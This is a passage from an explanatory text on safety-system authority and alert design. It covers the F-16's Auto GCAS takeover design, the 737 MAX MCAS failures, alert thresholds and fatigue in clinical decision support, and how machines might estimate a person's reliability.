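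The argument for this order is that almost every flight would end safely without the system, so a mistaken takeover nearly always endangers people who were in no danger. Unneeded pull-ups can also distract or disorient pilots, and pilots who get too many will switch the system off and lose its protection.

Auto GCAS does nothing in some cases where a system that intervened more readily might have saved the aircraft. Designers can accept this as long as the pilot is no worse off in those cases than without the system. Pilots would be worse off if they came to rely on the system and took risks they would otherwise have avoided.

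### How the takeover works

Auto GCAS has two main parts, a monitor that detects the danger and a controller that flies the escape. The monitor uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, then predicts the flight path and compares it with the mapped ground around it. If the comparison shows an imminent collision, the monitor triggers the controller, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

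A fighter needs only one escape manoeuvre, because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn tightly, so the FAA VAIL Project's design for them has at least three escape manoeuvres: straight ahead, left and right. The monitor also has to choose between them.

Engineers can check Auto GCAS, like a railway interlocking, far more thoroughly than they can check a learned model. Its success is therefore good evidence for its takeover design, but weak evidence that a less predictable system could safely have the same authority.

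### The nuisance budget

The Auto GCAS team had to find out how late a takeover must come for pilots not to resent it. Earlier systems had used height above the ground, but the team measured time instead, because height is a poor guide to urgency. In the Thunderbirds dive, the jet lost about 960 feet in 1.5 seconds, whereas an aircraft descending gently at 3,000 feet per minute would lose 75 feet in the same time.

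In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground under various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. From these tests, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, define a "nuisance budget". This is the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the moment when the aircraft's best possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

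The time limit was 1.5 seconds. Pilots also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. Niedober and colleagues concluded that the same limit would suit any aircraft, because the calculation already accounts for what each aircraft can do.

Every error in the terrain map, the sensors and the predicted recovery has to fit within those 1.5 seconds. Suppose the system's estimate of the time left can be wrong by up to e seconds in either direction. The earliest and latest moments at which it might act are then 2e apart, so

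2e ≤ 1.5, which gives e ≤ 0.75 seconds

With a larger error, no setting could avoid both nuisance takeovers and crashes. Improving the map or the sensors therefore helps more than changing the setting, which only reduces one kind of failure by increasing the other.

The method could work outside aviation, because skilled people show when they would act instead of approving a number. In a hospital or a control room, it would need a simulator. The people tested would also have to resemble those who will use the system, because a limit measured with experts might come too late for a trainee.

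### What the pilot sees and controls

As a collision approaches, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the left and right of the pilot's head-up display, a screen in the line of sight. They move towards each other and meet as the system begins to pull the aircraft up, so the pilot can see the takeover coming and may choose to pull up first.

The manoeuvre Auto GCAS flies is familiar to pilots, because they learn to escape in much the same way. Pilots can override the manoeuvre while it is happening and can switch the whole system off, so Auto GCAS is milder than a takeover they cannot stop.

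Before the system entered service, Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed fifteen test pilots who had flown with it. The pilots had worked with it for a median of two and a half years, and they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar pull-up also helped.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues give a fuller account of the same pilots in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Eleven of them marked on a graph how their trust compared with the system's capability at first and at the end. Most began with too little trust and finished just below the line marking ideal trust. Most of the 15 pilots were also comfortable with a computer doing the whole job and telling them afterwards. That is striking in a profession that prizes self-reliance, but the pilots had helped to develop the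 system, which may have made them judge it more favourably. The graph also records their own view of the system's capability.

Several pilots thought Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves, an attitude that could lead them to switch it off. The researchers also heard a rumour that the system had failed in a crash, but the aircraft that crashed did not have it.

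The pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who tested the system during development generally wanted them off, because they feared pilots would use them to judge how low they could fly. Those who tested it for operational use generally wanted them on. The disagreement suggests that a display can help people learn how a system behaves and still tempt them to misuse it once they have learned.

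Ordinary F-16 pilots gave similar answers in interviews from the system's first year in service, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017). The pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree, partly because it had saved lives. They kept a healthy scepticism and attributed faults to hardware. To the researchers' surprise, pilots reported that a takeover did not damage their reputations. This matters for any system that corrects experts, because an expert who fears embarrassment has a reason to disable it. The study also found that the chevrons might change how pilots fly.

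### How many lives, and is the record perfect?

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. One pilot was a student who fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the jet level and began to pull up, and the student came round and pulled harder. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither page is dated, and Lockheed Martin's still describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a plan, so the true total may well be higher. Israel is also fitting a similar takeover system to its F-16s, under a defence ministry contract worth tens of millions of dollars that the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported in December 2026 in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

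The FAA VAIL Project goes further, claiming that the F-16 has had no accidents of this type in the more than eight years since the system was installed. This is wrong for US F-16s as a whole, because the Thunderbirds jet was working normally when it hit the ground with an incapacitated pilot, more than three years after Auto GCAS entered service. The accident report does not mention Auto GCAS, so it is unclear whether that jet had the system and, if so, whether it was on.

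Other F-16 losses do not clearly contradict the claim. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that investigators blamed a partial loss of electrical power, and *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) describes a possible bird strike. The pilots also ejected from a Thunderbirds jet in December 2025 (White, 2026, *Thunderbird's 360-camera captured pilot's safe ejection during crash*) and from a jet in Germany (Ryan, 2026, *F-16 Accident At Spangdahlem Injures Pilot*). Ejecting suggests a pilot was aware of the danger, but it does not establish the cause. The record may therefore be perfect for F-16s with the system fitted and switched on, but that depends partly on what equipment was aboard the jet that crashed in 2018.

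Even if Auto GCAS had never failed, 12 rescues would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent, by the same calculation as for the controller's 12 correct interventions. The designers aimed for the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this type. The rescues are too few to confirm that figure, so confidence in it has to come from flight tests and from analysing those accidents.

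### Will protected pilots take more risks?

Auto GCAS could make pilots bolder. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having it would change how they flew, though its designers had assumed it wouldn't. One reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. Koltai and colleagues point out that fighter pilots learn to use every tool that gives them an advantage, and a system that pulls them up near the ground could become such a tool.

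By a rough calculation, if the system prevents 98 per cent of crashes, 2 per cent would remain, so pilots would have to become bold enough to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. If the system is active in only 90 per cent of dangerous situations, because pilots have switched it off or it has inhibited itself in the rest, it prevents about 88 per cent of crashes. Getting into danger eight or nine times as often would then cancel the benefit.

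Such a large change in behaviour seems unlikely, so the risk justifies monitoring how pilots fly but not removing the system. The danger is greatest for a pilot who picks up bolder habits in a protected jet and then flies an unprotected one. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment that compares the altitudes of pilots with and without the chevrons. An air force could also compare pilots' minimum heights before and after it installs the system.

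### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, shows the danger of giving a system the power to act without these safeguards. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reported too high an angle of attack, and the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the software used only one at a time. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

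MCAS was meant to improve handling, not to correct pilots' decisions, but it could move a powerful control against them. By the standards of Auto GCAS, it failed on all three principles:

| Principle | Auto GCAS | Original 737 MAX software |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Inhibits itself if it cannot verify its sensors | Acted on one sensor without comparing it with the other |
| Do not impede | Acts once, at the last moment, then returns control | Acted during normal climbs, and again after pilots had corrected it |
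| Avoid the hazard | Responds to an imminent collision | Responded to a high angle of attack that did not exist, and so created the hazard |

Pilots could stop the software by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser, but they first had to recognise what was wrong amid several other warnings. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing had issued guidance, also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again.

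An off switch therefore gives little protection unless people can recognise the fault and regain control in time. Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors, does not act if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle rises too high. Boeing also limited the software's power so that pilots can always counter it with the control column. These changes bring it much closer to the first two principles of Auto GCAS.

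### Who should have the last word?

Advocates of human authority can point to the crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. People can notice that a system is wrong in a way its designers never foresaw, and they may know things that no sensor records. People also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a software fault can affect every aircraft in a fleet. The moral argument is that it is unfair to hold a pilot or doctor responsible for an outcome they had no power to change.

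But an override is also available to people who should not use it. A disoriented pilot may be certain that the jet is level and resist the system's correct pull-up. The Germanwings co-pilot would have defeated any protection that he could switch off, which is why Lawless wants machines to be able to override a "dysfunctional" human. A system with final authority still depends on human judgement. Its designers and regulators decided in advance how it should act, when they had time to test that decision, whereas a pilot may have two seconds.

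Airliners already use both approaches. Airbus's computers normally refuse commands that would take the aircraft beyond certain limits, while those on Boeing's 777 resist such commands but let the pilot override the resistance. Both designs have long, good safety records, so airline experience does not establish a general rule about which is better.

How much an override weakens protection depends on who would use it. An unconscious pilot will not touch it, so keeping it does not weaken protection against crashes caused by fainting, but it does weaken protection against deliberate crashes and those caused by disorientation. Someone choosing a design therefore needs to know how common each cause is in that setting.

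They also need to know how often people who try to override the system are right. Let r be that share, L_s the loss from preventing a correct override, and L_p the loss from allowing a wrong one. The person should have the last word if

r × L_s > (1 − r) × L_p

If both mistakes would destroy the aircraft, the losses are equal and the person should decide whenever they are right more than half the time. Simulator tests can estimate how often the person is right (r), but only if the system fails in the simulator about as often as it does in service. If testers make every takeover wrong, every override will appear correct and the estimate of r will be too high.

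A third option, when there is time, may be for the system to ask someone else, such as a second pilot or an authorised person on the ground, to confirm a takeover. The Germanwings descent lasted about ten minutes, which was long enough in principle, but a fighter with two seconds left to decide does not have time for this. Asking for confirmation would avoid giving either the co-pilot or the software sole control, although it would create a new route for attackers and a new way for a false alarm to endanger a flight.

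In fighters, the evidence favours letting the pilot override the system. The override does not reduce protection when the pilot has fainted, because an unconscious pilot cannot use it. Combat may also give pilots good reasons to fly low, and they have accepted the system with an override. It is still unclear whether airliner pilots should be able to override a system meant to prevent deliberate crashes, because such crashes are so rare that even a tiny rate of wrongful takeovers could do more harm than good.

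### Requirements

1. For every measurement that can trigger a block or takeover, the system must compare at least two independent sources and must not act when they disagree. Testers should feed it false values from each source in turn, including believable ones, for at least 299 independent runs per source. A single wrongful intervention fails the test. Passing it puts the failure rate for the tested faults below about 1 per cent at the 95 per cent level.
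2. If the person has the last word, they must be able to cancel a wrongful takeover with one familiar control action, without first working out its cause. At least 59 typical users should each face one such takeover in a simulator, without advance notice and among the other alarms that the fault would set off. Every one of them must regain control before the last time to decide, which puts the failure rate below about 5 per cent at the same level.

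## Setting the threshold at which the system interrupts

After choosing a level of authority, a designer has to decide how likely an error must be before the system uses that authority. The designers of Auto GCAS could use the nuisance budget to set their limit in seconds because a diving jet's path is predictable. A system that reviews a diagnosis or a switching plan can usually only estimate the probability that the person is wrong.

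### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alert about a harmful error is a hit, and an alert about a sound decision is a false alarm. Silence is a miss if the decision is a harmful error and correct if it is sound. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are harmful errors, a system that catches 90 per cent of the errors but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound decisions will produce 45 hits and 95 false alarms.

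| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 45 hits | 5 misses | 50 |
| Sound decisions | 95 false alarms | 855 correct silences | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 decisions, so its developer could truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate. But its precision is only 45 / 140, or 32 per cent, so the people who receive its alerts will find about two in three of them wrong. Sound decisions outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more alerts than the errors do.

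In general, if b is the share of decisions that are errors (the base rate), h the share of errors that the system catches and f the share of sound decisions that it wrongly flags,

precision = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching the last few errors does. If the system flagged 2 per cent of sound decisions instead of 10, it would raise 19 false alarms instead of 95, and its precision would be 45 / 64, or 70 per cent. If it caught every error but still flagged 10 per cent of sound decisions, its precision would be 34 per cent.

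Precision also depends on how often people make wrong decisions. If they improve until only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, the system at its original settings produces 9 hits and 99 false alarms, a precision of about 8 per cent. People now see 11 false alarms for every error it catches, up from about two. The system can still tell errors from sound decisions as well as before, but a manager who tracked only precision would conclude that it had got worse.

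An overseeing system can cause this decline itself if people learn from its warnings to avoid errors. Korom and colleagues found that among clinicians who could see AI Consult's warnings, the share of visits in which its first review of some part of the record was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Among clinicians who could not see the warnings, the share stayed at 45 to 50 per cent. For the same reason, a precision figure from a clinic staffed by trainees may be much too high for a specialist hospital.

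### How likely must an error be?

An interruption is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. It prevents harm only if the decision really is wrong and the person acts on the alert. Let p be the probability that the decision is wrong, a the chance that the person acts on a correct alert, L the loss they avoid by doing so, and c the cost of interrupting them. The system should interrupt when

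p × a × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (a × L)

If preventing an error is worth 20 interruptions, L = 20 and c = 1. The threshold is then 5 per cent if people always act on correct alerts (a = 1) and 10 per cent if they act on half of them (a = 0.5). An alert that is wrong nine times out of ten can therefore be worth raising if the error is serious and the interruption is minor.

In the original example, 45 correct alerts worth 20 each, minus 1 for each of the 140 interruptions, give a net gain of 760 if people act on every correct alert. Once the workforce has improved, the gain falls to (9 × 20) − 108 = 72. If people also act on only half of the correct alerts, it becomes (9 × 10) − 108 = −18, and the clinic would do better to turn the alerts off or raise the threshold.

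These totals are averages across all alerts, but the threshold applies to each alert separately. A system with a precision of 32 per cent may raise many alerts that have only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and a designer should remove those first. This requires the system's probabilities to be calibrated. For example, about one in ten of the decisions it gives a 10 per cent chance of error should be wrong.

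The burden of an interruption, c, varies too. Taking ten seconds of a grid operator's attention does little harm on a quiet night and much more during a storm. If c rises from 1 to 4, the 5 per cent threshold becomes 20 per cent. Measuring c can be hard even in one organisation. In the study by Korom and colleagues, visits to Penda's clinicians took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, but in a later trial the median was 11 minutes for both groups.

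### How false alerts weaken true ones

People who receive many false alerts tend to act on fewer alerts of any kind, which reduces a. Correct alerts then prevent fewer errors, so the threshold should rise. If the designer instead responds by adding alerts, people may ignore even more of them. Hospital staff call the result alert fatigue.

The table shows how large the effect could be, assuming that people act on correct alerts at a rate equal to the system's precision. For example, if 32 per cent of alerts are correct, people act on 32 per cent of those correct alerts. The table uses the earlier case of 50 errors in 1,000 decisions.

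| System | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors, wrongly flags 10% of sound decisions | 45 | 95 | 32% | 14 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% | 32 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 35 | 5 | 88% | 31 |

The third system misses three times as many errors as the first but prevents about twice as many. Real people will not follow this rule exactly, but a designer who maximises the number of errors caught, without measuring how people respond, could easily choose the worst of the three.

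*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for the effect in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The data covered more than 1.2 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and screening tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. In the threshold formula, a fall of that size would lower *a* from 0.5 to 0.35 and raise the threshold from 10 to about 14 per cent.

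Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. This makes sense because a repeat is less likely to be right than the original. If clinicians act on 80 per cent of the 45 correct alerts in the example and dismiss 90 per cent of the 95 false ones, they dismiss about 9 correct alerts and 86 false ones. If the system showed all the dismissed alerts again, fewer than 10 per cent of them would be correct.

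The New York data do not establish the whole loop. Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones and did not check which alerts were right. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have had sicker patients or differed in other ways, and the analysis adjusted for only some of these differences. If clinicians simply grew numb to a familiar message, acceptance of six newly introduced reminders should have declined over time, but it did not. The number of alerts and their usefulness seem to matter more than how long they have been in use.

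Evidence from patient monitoring bears more directly on false alarms. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Several linked frequent false alarms to slower or weaker responses, and some nurses turned the alarms off, as fighter pilots had done with ground warnings.

### How often clinicians override alerts

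Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they see. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of warnings that two medicines may interact and found an override rate of 79.8 per cent. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put it at 90 per cent.

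A high override rate does not by itself show that people are ignoring good advice. In the example with 50 errors, a perfect clinician would override 95 of the 140 alerts, or 68 per cent. With 10 errors, the same clinician would override 92 per cent. The a in the threshold formula is the chance of acting on a correct alert, so calculating it from the override rate requires knowing which alerts were correct. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that, in studies that judged whether overrides were appropriate, the inappropriate share ranged from 3.2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Only five of their 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

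In an extreme case, clinicians at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Many of the alerts were probably needless. Fewer than one in ten concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 52 per cent of cases, the patient had already received the prescribed drug after the hospital recorded the allergy, which suggests that they could tolerate it.

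But clinicians also overrode 98.5 per cent of the alerts about allergies with potentially life-threatening reactions. In Lee and See's terms this is very poor resolution, since the response hardly varied with the danger. The reasons clinicians gave explain little about the overrides. The most common was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions, but physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often chose a meaningless reason to get past the alert.

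Clinicians can be much more likely to accept alerts that are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 per cent, and the rate stayed between 60 and 66 per cent every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40 per cent of alerts for patients with a record of having taken such a painkiller and 96 per cent for patients without one. In Birmingham, by contrast, a patient's earlier use of the drug made almost no difference to the override rate. Clinicians may weigh each alert when they get a manageable number of specific ones and dismiss alerts by habit when they get too many, though the two sets of alerts also differ in other ways.

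Acceptance can also be low when the advice is good. In the 2026 trial of AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*), expert physicians rated the advice in about 92 per cent of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in 57.3 per cent. The 92 per cent figure does not measure precision, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the clinician has made no serious error.

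### AI Consult's three colours

Between interrupting people and staying silent, a system can show less certain or less serious concerns in a way that takes less attention. AI Consult's yellow bell takes little of a clinician's attention, but the clinician may never open it. A red warning is harder to miss but takes more attention.

The threshold formula extends to this choice. Suppose that L is 20, a red warning has a penalty of 1 and a yellow alert has a penalty of 0.2. Suppose also that people act on 90 per cent of correct red warnings and 50 per cent of correct yellow alerts.

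Yellow is better than silence when p × 0.5 × 20 > 0.2, so p > 2 per cent.

Red is better than yellow when p × (0.9 − 0.5) × 20 > 1 − 0.2, so p > 10 per cent.

The system should show green below 2 per cent, yellow from 2 to 10 per cent, and red above that. For an error ten times as harmful, the limits fall to 0.2 and 1 per cent.

Penda reserved red for problems where harm was highly likely or would be severe, which fits this reasoning, but AI Consult has no numerical threshold. Its instructions to the language model describe each colour in words and give examples for each part of the visit. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Adjusting the threshold therefore means rewriting the instructions and testing how the returned colours change.

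Korom and colleagues checked the colours against independent physicians' ratings of the finished records. The table gives the share of records with an error for each part of the visit, grouped by the colour of AI Consult's last review.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

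The colours distinguished better treatment and diagnosis from worse, but were not a useful guide to whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the records with a green tick. Their judgements are an imperfect standard, however, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

Penda's first design had only red warnings. Testing showed that many useful suggestions were of moderate importance, so the team added yellow ones. They added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case a warning was coming.

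A yellow alert can still concern something serious. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold, but the tool displayed a yellow box that suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. She says the child would have gone home if she hadn't opened the box. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and says the others are seldom wrong, so an alert that changes nothing need not destroy a clinician's trust.

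### When to run each review

A correct alert can fail because it comes at the wrong moment. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else.

Penda first considered running AI Consult only when a clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and changing them in front of the patient was awkward. The team instead ran it when the clinician moved out of one of five fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. At those points the clinician has made a decision but can still change it easily.

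This created a new problem. While a clinician was typing notes, a red warning about an earlier field could appear. When the clinician clicked to acknowledge the warning, the cursor left the notes, and the software assumed they were finished. It then reviewed the half-written notes, found them incomplete and raised another red warning. The engineers broke the cycle by no longer counting an acknowledgement as leaving a field. The model's judgement of the half-written notes may have been reasonable, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the fault.

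Conventional software has similar faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about unverified medicines that appears if a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished checking it.

Penda also had to decide how complete a record must be. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, triggered a red warning because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also showed red for many missing details of the patient's history. These requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In the formula, c was high and a was probably low.

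When many clinicians used the tool at once, its responses slowed until they came too late to be useful. Penda rebuilt the software so that the average response took less than three seconds. Some clinicians still wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicines, and Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

Coaching is another way to increase a without changing the threshold. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to about 20 per cent, but stayed at about 40 per cent among clinicians who could not see the warnings. The risk of such a target is that clinicians can turn a red warning green by editing the notes without improving the care.

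### The trial of a near-blocking alert

A designer may respond to ignored alerts by making them harder to ignore, but this can cause problems, as Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania showed in a randomized trial published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both increases the risk of bleeding, and Strom told Penn Medicine that the combination was one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

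The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. When a clinician in the first group tried to order one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other, or to order both at once, the computer blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get around the block by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the combination, as was usual at the hospitals.

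The trial began in August 2006. Strom and colleagues counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded as desired to 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2 per cent) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5 per cent). But the near-block also delayed treatment that four patients needed, two with warfarin and two with the antibiotic. *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, in International Business Times, reports that the delays lasted up to three days. The researchers stopped the trial early, in February 2007. Penn Medicine reports that the delays injured no one, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had "caused harm".

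The main measure counted every abandoned order as a desired outcome, whether the order was dangerous or necessary. If clinicians in the first group had behaved like the control group, they would have abandoned about 26 orders instead of 111. The near-block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders and caused four known delays, or one for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how many of the 85 would have led to bleeding, and how severe it would have been.

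The original threshold formula leaves this harm out, because it assumes that a false alert costs only the interruption. Let d be the chance that a false alert makes someone give up a sound decision, and D the harm that results. The system should then intervene only when

p × a × L > c + (1 − p) × d × D

With L = 20, c = 1 and D = 4, the threshold is 5 per cent if people always act on correct alerts and never on false ones. If everyone obeys every alert, as with a true block, a and d are both 1 and the threshold rises to 21 per cent. People obey more forceful alerts more often, whether the alerts are correct or false, so a threshold that suits a warning is too low for a block.

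The ethics board thought the near-block so obviously beneficial that the control group might come to harm without it, so it allowed the trial only if the researchers monitored patients' safety. The monitoring instead revealed the delays in the group that had the near-block. A hospital that had installed the near-block and tracked only how often clinicians obeyed it would have recorded a fourfold improvement and missed the delays.

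The trial's result is not an argument against all interruptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found randomized evidence for alerts that interrupt but none for alerts that wait for the clinician to look. The trial does show that designers who make an exception slow or awkward must count the people who need it. In the trial, anyone with a good reason that was not on the computer's list had to telephone.

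### Requirements

1. Before launch, and after any change to the model, its instructions or its triggers, the system must run in shadow mode, reviewing real decisions without showing its alerts. Experts who cannot see its verdicts should judge at least 200 randomly chosen alerts of each type, together with a random sample of decisions that drew no alert. For each type, the lower 95 per cent limit on precision must exceed the threshold, calculated from values of a, L, c, d and D that the organisation has set beforehand. If the threshold is 10 per cent, 30 correct alerts out of 200 would pass. The organisation must repeat the test at least once a year and report the hit and false-alarm rates alongside precision, so that it can tell a worse system from a better workforce.
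2. For any forced acknowledgement or block, at least 59 typical users should each make a sound decision in a simulator that the system wrongly flags. Some must have reasons that are not on its list of exceptions. Every user must be able to carry out the sound decision before the last time to decide, and no alert may reappear unless the record has changed. Passing puts the rate of harmful delay below about 5 per cent at the 95 per cent level.

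## How the system should judge the person

The chance that a decision is wrong depends on who makes it as well as on the case. Suppose a patient's record contains a sign that is five times as common when the decision is wrong as when it is sound. The sign raises the chance of an error to about 9 per cent for a clinician who makes such errors in 2 per cent of cases, but to only about 2.5 per cent for one who makes them in 0.5 per cent of cases. If the system interrupts when the chance of an error is above 5 per cent, it should interrupt the first clinician but not the second. It therefore needs an estimate of each clinician's reliability, which is called artificial trust.

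### Trusting everyone or no one

Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020), in *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a machine without an estimate of how far it can trust a person has to trust people either completely or not at all. In their example, a person positions an electric car battery and a robot loosens the screws. If the person puts the battery in the wrong way round, a robot with complete trust may drive its screwdriver into the battery modules. A robot with no trust has to check everything the person does, which slows the work. The paper proposes a robot that reduces its force or speed when its trust in the person falls.

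An oversight system that assumed every decision was sound would never intervene and so would protect nobody. At the other extreme, a system could require a check of every decision, but if a hospital wrote 2,000 prescriptions a day and a pharmacist spent three minutes checking each, the checks would take 100 hours of work a day.

### What the system can observe

A system can observe what people do, but it has to infer their skill, intent and present state. Most of the signs it observes have more than one explanation. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) calls the observable signs "manifesta" and the inner qualities "krypta".

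| What the system must infer | What it can observe | How this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Past decisions and their results | An expert who takes the hardest cases may have a worse record than a beginner |
| Intent | Commands, ignored instructions, departures from procedure | A pilot who descends fast may be responding to a loss of cabin pressure |
| Present state | Eyelids, gaze, reaction times, movements of the controls | An operator who sits still may be concentrating |

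The qualities that matter depend on the work. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that skill may be enough on an assembly line, whereas a search-and-rescue team also has to make moral decisions. They add that temporary teams often rely on "swift trust", a first impression that members correct later. Such an impression would be a poor basis for overruling a doctor on their first night at a hospital. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate inner qualities from behaviour, but according to the same chapter, none had succeeded when tested on estimating people's trustworthiness during real interaction.

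### Estimating skill from 20 decisions

The simplest estimate of skill comes from counting right and wrong decisions. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, represent trust as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Its mean is

α / (α + β)

where α measures good experiences and β bad ones. Their model describes people's trust in drones, but a machine can use the same arithmetic to judge a person. If it treats every success rate as equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), α and β both begin at 1. Someone who then gets 18 of 20 decisions right has an estimated success rate of

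(18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 19/22, or 86 per cent

Suppose that five of those decisions were on night shifts, and that three of the five were right. The estimate for nights is

(3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 4/7, or 57 per cent

Five cases are far too few to establish that this person is unreliable at night, though the system's estimate suggests it. The 95 per cent range for the night estimate runs from 22 to 88 per cent, which includes the overall figure of 86. One more right decision among the five would have raised the estimate to 71 per cent, and one fewer would have lowered it to 43.

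Both of the person's errors happened at night. If the time of day made no difference, this would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. That is weaker evidence than it may look, because a computer can split a record in many ways, such as by weekday, ward or type of patient. If it tried ten unrelated splits, each with the same 5 per cent chance of a false pattern, it would find at least one false pattern about 40 per cent of the time.

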